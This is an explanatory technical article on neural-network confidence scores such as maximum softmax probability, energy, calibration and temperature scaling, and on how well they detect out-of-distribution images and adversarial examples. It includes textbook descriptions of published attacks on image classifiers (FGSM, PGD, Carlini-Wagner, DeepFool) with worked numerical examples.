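# Classifier confidence scores as detectors of out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

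## What a confidence score is and how it is tested as a detector

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, or tissue scans into healthy and diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learned to do this from labelled examples. A network with ten classes returns one of those ten for any input, even random noise or a photograph of something outside the list. A confidence score is a number that accompanies the answer. Ideally it is high when the answer can be trusted and low otherwise, so that an operator can discard low-scoring inputs or pass them to a person.

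The simplest scores come directly from the classifier's output and take almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the best known of them as a detector. Researchers have since used it and similar scores to look for ordinary mistakes, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs altered by an attacker.

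### From logits to scores

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of a K-class network into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the classes. The formula guarantees that the results have the form of probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions with a p of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

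A logit-based score uses only the logits from one forward pass. Five such scores are in common use. The table gives their formulas and their values for two invented sets of logits, where the second set adds 5 to every entry of the first.

| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (9, 6, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | largest pₖ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Logit margin | largest zₖ minus second-largest zₖ | 3 | 3 |
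| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | largest zₖ | 4 | 9 |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | −4.07 | −9.07 |

For the logits (4, 1, 0) the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, and 54.6 divided by 58.3 is 0.94. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, about 148, and the factor cancels in the division. MSP therefore stays where it was, and so do the margin and the entropy, which also depend only on differences between logits. The maximum logit and the energy move by 5. (Entropy and energy run the other way from the rest: low values mean high confidence, so users flip the sign before setting a threshold.)

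Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score for classifiers and showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In the example, −4.066 + 4 = −0.066, and exp(−0.066) is 0.94. They argue that for inputs like the training data, the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses information that energy keeps. They add that training pushes down the energy of the training inputs. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change that probability or the loss. The overall level of the logits is therefore a by-product of training, and it may or may not be informative in a given network.

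With two classes, MSP and the margin are interchangeable, because a margin of m always gives an MSP of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). With more classes, the margin still depends only on the top two, while MSP depends on all of them. In a network with 1,000 classes, a margin of 3 gives an MSP of about 0.95 if the other 998 classes score far below the top two, but about 0.02 if they are all tied with the runner-up.

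### Three questions for one number

To turn a score into a detector, an operator picks a threshold, accepts the inputs that score at or above it and rejects the rest. The same rule can be used to detect three different things: wrong predictions, inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and adversarial inputs, which somebody has tampered with. Hendrycks and Gimpel separated these problems from the start. They treated the first two as distinct but related and left adversarial inputs to another paper.

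Whether a low confidence score is correct depends on what the detector is meant to find. Take a classifier for cats and dogs. A dim photograph of a small, fluffy dog may come from the training distribution, yet the network may give both labels similar scores. A cartoon cat comes from a different distribution, but the network may still label it correctly. An aeroplane is also out of distribution, and any label the network gives it will be wrong. If an attacker slightly changes a few pixel values in a cat photograph, it can look ordinary to a person but get the label "dog". A low score for the cartoon cat would be correct if the aim is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but a false alarm if the aim is to detect wrong labels.

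Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this difference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Logit-based scores measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class fits best, rather than whether the input belongs to the known distribution at all. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn the features that would show whether an input is outside that distribution. If an aeroplane shares some feature that separates the two animals, the network will classify it with high confidence. The argument is sound, but it shows only that such failures can occur, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

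Inputs from another distribution can differ from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known classes still apply, as when photographs become cartoons, handwriting becomes type, or a new hospital uses a different scanner. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the network never learned, so every label it can give is wrong. Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is then close to the same task as detecting misclassifications. The two tasks differ more under covariate shift, because many of the network's answers may still be right.

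Researchers also divide semantic shift by distance. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as a wolf resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs, such as a close-up of woven cloth, do not. The line between them is a convention. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which surveys detectors, lists the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist as far-OOD for one method and near-OOD for another, although both methods use ImageNet, the standard set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, as the known distribution. Averages over "far" datasets are therefore not always comparable between papers.

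Adversarial inputs fit this scheme badly. Lorenz and colleagues count attacks on the classifier as covariate shift, because the image keeps its meaning while its pixel values change. This describes the input fairly but omits how it was made. An attacker searches for a change that makes the classifier fail, whereas a new scanner changes images without regard to the classifier.

### Calibration and temperature

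A score can be useful in two ways. It can put the inputs in the right order, trustworthy ones on top, or it can also mean what it appears to mean as a probability. The second property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. Formally, for every level p,

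P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

The probability in this definition is taken over a population of inputs. A confidence of 0.8 for one photograph therefore describes all inputs that receive 0.8, and it holds only as long as new inputs come from the same population. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data follow the same distribution.

In practice testers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

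ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for detecting errors. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers. A poorly calibrated score can also separate them perfectly. If every right answer scores 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, the scores are poor probabilities, but a threshold between them catches every error.

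The most popular repair for calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. For the logits (4, 1, 0), T = 2 lowers MSP from 0.94 to 0.74, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.997. The user chooses the T that minimises the average of −log p for the true class on labelled data that the network did not train on.

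Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, so the logits keep their order and the predicted label and accuracy do not change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that among all methods that apply one linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that always preserves the predicted labels. They also prove that raising T raises the entropy, and they note that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration data, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 1. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is small, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

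Papers disagree on whether temperature scaling can change how MSP ranks different inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) states that it leaves the ranking unchanged. This is true for two classes but can fail with three or more, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. At T = 1, A has the higher MSP. At T = 0.3, A's MSP rises to 0.59 and B's to 0.77, so B ranks higher. This happens because a low temperature magnifies the ratio between the top probability and each of the others. B's three weaker classes lose most of their share, while A's second class, which was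 nearly as probable as its first, keeps a large one.

Rabanser and Papernot regard this reordering as inherently limited, since temperature adds no new information about the input. It still makes published figures harder to compare. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) addresses this by reporting its MSP results both before and after scaling. Ranking by the logit margin avoids the problem, because scaling multiplies every margin by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

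### Five ways to alter an input

An adversarial example usually starts as an input that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker alters it to change the classifier's label, and tries to keep the alteration small enough that a person would still label the input the same way. The attack is called targeted if it must produce one particular label and untargeted if any wrong label is enough.

Researchers commonly measure how small a change to an image is in one of three ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which takes all the changes into account. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance by which the attacker may change the image.

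A budget of 8/255 is an L∞ budget, which limits how much each colour value in an image can change but not how many values change. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these to between 0 and 1, so one step becomes 1/255. The attacker can therefore raise or lower every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

That freedom matters more than the eight steps do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the arithmetic for a linear unit, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the output shifts by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of average size 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the shift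 is about 4.7, more than the margin of 3 in the example above. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same calculation to work.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea directly. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J, which shows for each input value whether raising it makes the true label y less likely, and then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

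x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The goal is speed. One gradient and one step suffice, and the result need not be the smallest or the most damaging change available.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and, after each step, moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget, an operation written here as Π:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

The attacker seeks the highest loss that the budget permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of PGD and start PGD from many random points within the budget. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, which is why PGD became the standard test. The conjecture is unproven and covers only such attackers, so withstanding PGD does not prove that a network is safe.

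Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the problem around. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, the attacker fixes the wrong label t and looks for the smallest change δ that produces it. In the L2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(largest zᵢ(x′) among i ≠ t, minus zₜ(x′); −κ)

Here c balances the size of the change against success, and a search finds the smallest c that works. The number κ directly affects confidence scores because it is the logit margin by which the attacker wants the wrong label to win. At κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the attacker only needs to reach the boundary between two labels. At κ = 10, the optimiser continues until the wrong label leads by 10, which in a three-class network means an MSP above 0.999. A description of the Carlini-Wagner attack used to test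 a detector is therefore incomplete without the value of κ.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also looks for the smallest L2 change but accepts any wrong label. The attacker pretends that the boundaries between classes are flat, finds the nearest one, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. In the notation of *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), slightly simplified, one step is

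xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (|gap| / ‖w‖²) · w

The gap is the network's output for the current label minus its output for the rival, and w is the gradient of the rival's output minus the gradient of the current label's output. If the gap is 3 and w has length 6, the estimated distance to the boundary is 3/6 = 0.5.

An adversarial patch changes only one region of an image, such as a small rectangle, like a sticker placed on the scene. In the simplest version, the pixels inside the region may take any value. Lorenz and colleagues use a milder version, masked PGD, which takes ordinary PGD steps only inside the rectangle and keeps the changes within a budget ε.

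As defined here, all five attacks are non-adaptive, because their formulas use the classifier's outputs but include no term for a detector. An attacker who knows the detector can add such a term. The attacks also affect the confidence score differently, since one that stops at the decision boundary ends with a small margin, while one that continues past it may end with a larger margin.

### Measuring a detector

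Hendrycks and Gimpel note that accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because bad inputs are usually rare. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are bad, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. The usual measures are instead based on how the inputs rank by confidence score.

| Score | Prediction | Origin of the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | right | training distribution |
| 0.95 | right | training distribution |
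| 0.92 | wrong | training distribution |
| 0.90 | right | elsewhere |
| 0.80 | right | training distribution |
| 0.70 | wrong | elsewhere |
| 0.60 | right | training distribution |
| 0.50 | wrong | elsewhere |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good input scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For misclassification detection, the good inputs are the five right predictions and the bad ones are the three wrong predictions, which makes 15 pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. For OOD detection, the eight scores are the same, but the input at 0.92 counts as good and the one at 0.90 as bad. The good input then scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 bad inputs tend to score higher than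 good ones. If an attacker raised the scores of the three bad inputs above 0.99, the AUROC would be 0 and the detector would reject the good inputs first.

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of the good inputs, then calculates the share of bad inputs it also accepts. With five good inputs, 95% means all five. For misclassification, the threshold drops to 0.60, which lets in the errors at 0.92 and 0.70, so FPR95 is two in three. A threshold of 0.80 would reject the one correct prediction at 0.60 but let in only one error in three. FPR95 is therefore sensitive to the lowest-scoring good inputs, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose.

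The risk-coverage curve is useful to an operator who wants to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. A selective classifier is one that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the classifier answers only the top two of the eight inputs in the table, the risk is 0. The risk rises to 1/3 at three inputs because of the confident error at 0.92, falls to 1/5 at five, and ends at 3/8 when the classifier answers all eight. The average risk over the eight coverage levels is 0.22, which is a simple version of the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

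Rabanser and Papernot compare such curves with the best possible ordering, in which all the right predictions come before all the wrong ones. The risk would then stay at 0 up to a coverage of 5/8 and rise to 3/8 at full coverage, with an average of 0.10. A better score could remove the difference between 0.22 and 0.10. The remaining 0.10 comes from the classifier's mistakes, and no reordering can reduce it. Two classifiers with different accuracy can therefore have different AURCs even when their scores rank errors equally well.

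AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it does not depend on how common bad inputs are. If every wrong prediction in the table occurred twice, the AUROC would still be 0.73. But at a threshold of 0.80, two of the six accepted answers would be wrong instead of one of five, and the risk would rise from 20% to 33%. A detector with a good AUROC on a balanced test can therefore leave many bad inputs among the accepted ones where they are common, or raise mostly false alarms where they are rare.

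None of the three measures reflects calibration. The scores in the table average 0.80 but the accuracy is only 0.63, so this imaginary classifier is overconfident. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.66, close to the accuracy, but keeps the eight inputs in the same order, so the AUROC, the FPR95 and the risk-coverage curve don't change.

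## Softmax and logit scores on images from outside the training distribution

The usual test of a confidence score on unfamiliar images comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test images with images from another source, and checked whether the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the first group above the second. They trained their image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100). The table gives some of the results.

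| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on unfamiliar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | handwritten characters | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | typeface characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |

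The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, yet its AUROC on noise was 0.90 because real digits mostly scored even closer to 1. The same happened with ordinary mistakes. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MSP separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87, although the wrong answers had average confidences of 86%, 80% and 66%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own. An operator has to set the threshold from the scores of known good inputs, rather than choose 0.9 because it sounds safe.

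Maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked inputs less well when the new data resembled the training data. In one language test, a network learned to label the parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. MSP distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but weblogs with only 0.61, and the average confidence on weblogs was 93%. Many of those confident labels may have been right, since weblogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers, so these results don't necessarily mean the score failed.

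### Maximum logit and energy

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) that the largest logit itself is a better baseline for classifiers with many classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is given an image of a dog that could belong to either of two breeds. Both breeds get a logit of 12 and every other class gets 0, so MSP is 0.50. An unfamiliar object then gets one logit of 8 and zeros elsewhere, so its MSP is 0.75. MSP ranks the unfamiliar object above the dog, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly.

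The 2019 paper used ImageNet and Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, as the known distributions. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the maximum logit beat the maximum softmax probability on both datasets by all three measures. Both works also report that the advantage was harder to see in earlier, smaller experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of unfamiliar images. Replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and fell on two of the six sets. On one of these, close-up photographs of textures, AUROC dropped from 0.885 to 0.852 even though FPR95 improved from 59% to 53%. The improvement at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images therefore did not hold equally at all thresholds.

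Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. The two images have nearly equal confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. The example is less persuasive than it looks because a detector only needs to rank the CIFAR-10 image above the house number, and MSP already does. Energy helps only if it changes the order of some pairs, or if the confidences are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number.

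A familiar image can also have a low negative energy. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images, one with a confidence of 1.0 and a negative energy of 32.49, and the other with a confidence of 0.998 and a negative energy of 14.08. Both come from the training distribution, but the second is hard for the network, which ranked its true class 27th. The low negative energy helps to spot this mistake, but it would also make a novelty detector reject a familiar image.

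In later comparisons, neither score consistently outperformed MSP. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) trained on ImageNet on five sets of unfamiliar images. MSP had an average AUROC of 0.846 and the maximum logit 0.843. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests classifiers for narrow domains such as colon tissue, satellite photographs and rocks. Across seven datasets, the FPR95s of MSP and energy were within four points of each other, and on most datasets both were above 60%.

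*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a finding by Xia and Bouganis that many methods that beat MSP on OOD inputs are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. An operator who needs one score for both tasks may get worse results on the second by switching from MSP.

### Confidence far from the training data

These comparisons all use particular datasets. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

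One input and two classes are enough to see what follows. Say the training data lie between x = 0 and x = 4, and the last bend in either logit is at 4. To the right of it, the logits might be

z₁ = 2x + 1 and z₂ = x + 3

The margin is x − 2, so it keeps growing as x increases. MSP is 0.95 at x = 5 and 0.9997 at x = 10, and at x = 20 it differs from 1 by about 15 parts in a billion. The network had no training data in this range, and its confidence rises only because two straight lines with different slopes move apart.

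The general proof uses the same idea, with an input x multiplied by a growing number α. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a straight line can't return to a region it has left, and beyond some α the scaled input stays in one region. There the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the slopes for that class and aₖ is a constant. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ · x and the other logits grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

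The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This includes fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU and leaky ReLU units, and average or maximum pooling. It leaves out vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply functions of the input together.
- No two classes may have identical slopes in an outer region. Otherwise their logits could run parallel and the margin between them would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network.
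- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing a growing margin by a fixed T only delays the rise in confidence. The maximum logit and energy can in some cases identify these inputs, although Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can. If the two logits were −x and −2x, MSP would still approach 1 as x grows, but the maximum logit would fall without limit and a detector based on it would reject the input. That detector would accept the input in the first example, where both slopes are positive. The theorem doesn't determine which case occurs. The softmax is only part of the cause, since Hein and colleagues prove that networks whose units respond to the distance from training points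 assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

The last condition matters most for images. Their pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, and Hein and colleagues tested the idea by experiment. They multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then moved the results back into the valid pixel range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still had a confidence above 95%, so high-confidence noise is easy to find among valid images too.

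Results differ for unfamiliar images that nobody has selected for high confidence. The same CIFAR-10 network gave AUROCs of 0.83 on smoothed noise, 0.85 on house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-100. These are far from perfect, but well above the 0.5 that one might expect if confidence were unrelated to familiarity.

### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, try to explain why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs as well as it does. Its published AUROCs on such data range from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed to capture ignorance of unknown kinds of input typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce et al. reason that the AUROC should be about 0.5 if, as a common criticism holds, softmax can express doubt between known classes but not ignorance of an unknown kind of input.

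Their explanation concerns the last layer before the logits, which represents each image as a list of features z. Each class has a weight vector w, and its logit is the product of the lengths of w and z and the cosine of the angle between them. Confidence is high when z is long and points towards one class, and low when z is short or points between classes. MSP therefore flags an image as unfamiliar only if its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of nearly all the training images.

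Two tendencies make this more likely. The first is that ordinary training spreads the class vectors about evenly and gives them similar lengths. Three class vectors end up roughly 120 degrees apart, which leaves a lot of low-confidence space between them. Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by fixing the vectors in different positions before training the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every arrangement, but only the even arrangement and the one the network learned freely gave high AUROCs for distinguishing the digits from photographs of clothing.

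The second tendency is filtering. A deep network learns to pick out features that separate its classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so z is shorter and less well aligned with any class. Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in a simplified formula for K classes, where θ is the angle between z and the nearest class vector:

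MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the formula gives a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length and reducing the cosine to 0.5 lowers it to 0.70. As a check on filtering, researchers trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the most confidence were noisy but contained features that resembled digits.

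This account also explains why one-dimensional examples like the one above can mislead. A network with one or two inputs has no features to filter, and the obvious way for an input to be far from its training data is to have a very large value, whereas a photograph of an unknown object has ordinary pixel values. Filtering describes what usually happens to unselected images, so it doesn't remove the problem Hein and colleagues found. Their rescaled noise still received high confidence after they returned it to the valid range.

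Pearce and colleagues investigated why softmax sometimes fails to detect unfamiliar images. They trained a network on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4%. A second score, which measures how densely training images fill the surrounding region of feature space, gave 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point improvement to images whose features lie outside the training clusters but where softmax confidence is still high, which is the failure described by Hein and colleagues' theorem. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point shortfall from 100% to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-100 network, the improvement was 2.0 points and the remaining shortfall was 17.5.

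The split is only an estimate. It counts everything the density score misses as overlap, but Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that some of those misses could come from a poor density estimate. The 4.2 points also include the effect of familiar but ambiguous images. Still, if overlap is the larger cause, better formulas applied to the same logits can remove only a small part of the error.

Better features might improve detection. When the researchers repeated the test with a network pretrained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and nearly 100% for the density score. But these tests compared satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean plants, which hardly resemble one another. Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax may do less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

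### When a confident answer and a familiar image are different things

Feature overlap is also central to Li and colleagues' case against using classifiers as OOD detectors. They demonstrated a mistake like that of the aeroplane classified as a cat or a dog, using a small network trained on cars and trucks. The network labelled many images of dogs as trucks, with confidences that almost exactly matched those of real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

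Detectors can also reject familiar images when those images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be right. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The ambiguous photographs are a deliberately difficult subset, so this figure does not describe ImageNet as a whole. Still, a detector strict enough to reject many unfamiliar images will also reject many ambiguous ones.

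All the logit-based scores tested did about as well as chance on one class of unfamiliar images, the "Striped" photographs in the Textures dataset. A ResNet-50 often gave these pictures very high confidence.

Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. MSP averaged 66.5%, so it accepted about two in three unfamiliar images. Maximum logit, entropy and energy also averaged above 60%. With a ResNet-50, MSP accepted fewer ImageNet-OOD images than maximum logit did (77% against 80%) but more Textures images (66% against 54%).

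They found similar results in text with BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was at least 95% for every score. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, they report 83% to 88% in their table but above 92% in the main text. The SNLI result is weak evidence that the scores fail, because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. This makes it covariate shift, and BART may have been confident because it classified the pairs correctly.

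### Testing the features themselves

If the logits discard useful information, a detector might do better with the features from which they are computed. The Mahalanobis score, a common way to use these features, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features almost completely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

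Li and colleagues then estimated how well any detector could do using the features of ImageNet classifiers. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on the features of known and unknown images and tested it on other images from the same two groups. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have examples of the unknown images in advance. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder sets from the known images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which holds for linear separation. But the figure is an estimate and not a proven limit, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that the oracle missed.

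A second experiment suggests that the features contain much of the information needed to detect unknown images, but that it is hard to find. Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose a smaller set of feature directions, then computed the Mahalanobis score with only those. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions varied between test datasets, so a designer can't know which to keep without examples of the unknown images the classifier will receive. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

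Larger models reduced both problems but did not remove them. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. Even with this model's features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Real detectors did clearly worse than the oracle at every model size.

### Ensembles, outliers and other repairs

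An ensemble trains several networks and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about which network is right, which disappears as training data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the networks would all make the same predictions, even on aeroplanes, although aeroplanes would still be outside the distribution. To illustrate this, they trained a last layer for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using a Bayesian approximation, which keeps a range of plausible weights. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection performance fell towards that of a single network.

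The objection rules out disagreement as a general definition of unfamiliarity, but ensembles may still be useful with the limited data most projects have. The same argument implies that ensembles help most when data are scarce.

In outlier exposure, the network also trains on images from outside its classes and learns to give every class equal probability for them. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network this way on a large set of unlabelled web images reduced its average FPR95 with MSP from 51% to 8.5%. With an energy-based version of the training, the average FPR95 was 3.3%.

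Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, though not on MNIST digits, which look very unlike the training outliers. Their main objection is that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost more than 10% in accuracy on images that looked different but still belonged to its classes. Training a network to give low confidence to unusual images can also lower its confidence on unusual images of its own classes, such as cats.

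An extra class for "anything else" had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but couldn't reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Summing the Mahalanobis score and MSP helped some models on Textures but did not clearly help on the other two datasets.

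Modeling the images themselves does not necessarily avoid the classifier's failures. Li and colleagues point out that such a model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution, while detection depends on how that probability compares with the image's probability under some other distribution. In one test, they made a statistical model of ImageNet features fit the known images progressively worse, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

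### Large pre-trained models

Li and colleagues describe MSP as still highly competitive, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". But Li and colleagues object to treating good benchmark results as evidence that the method addresses the right question. A defender of MSP can reply that a detector can be useful in practice without being right in principle, and that better pre-training may give networks the features they lack.

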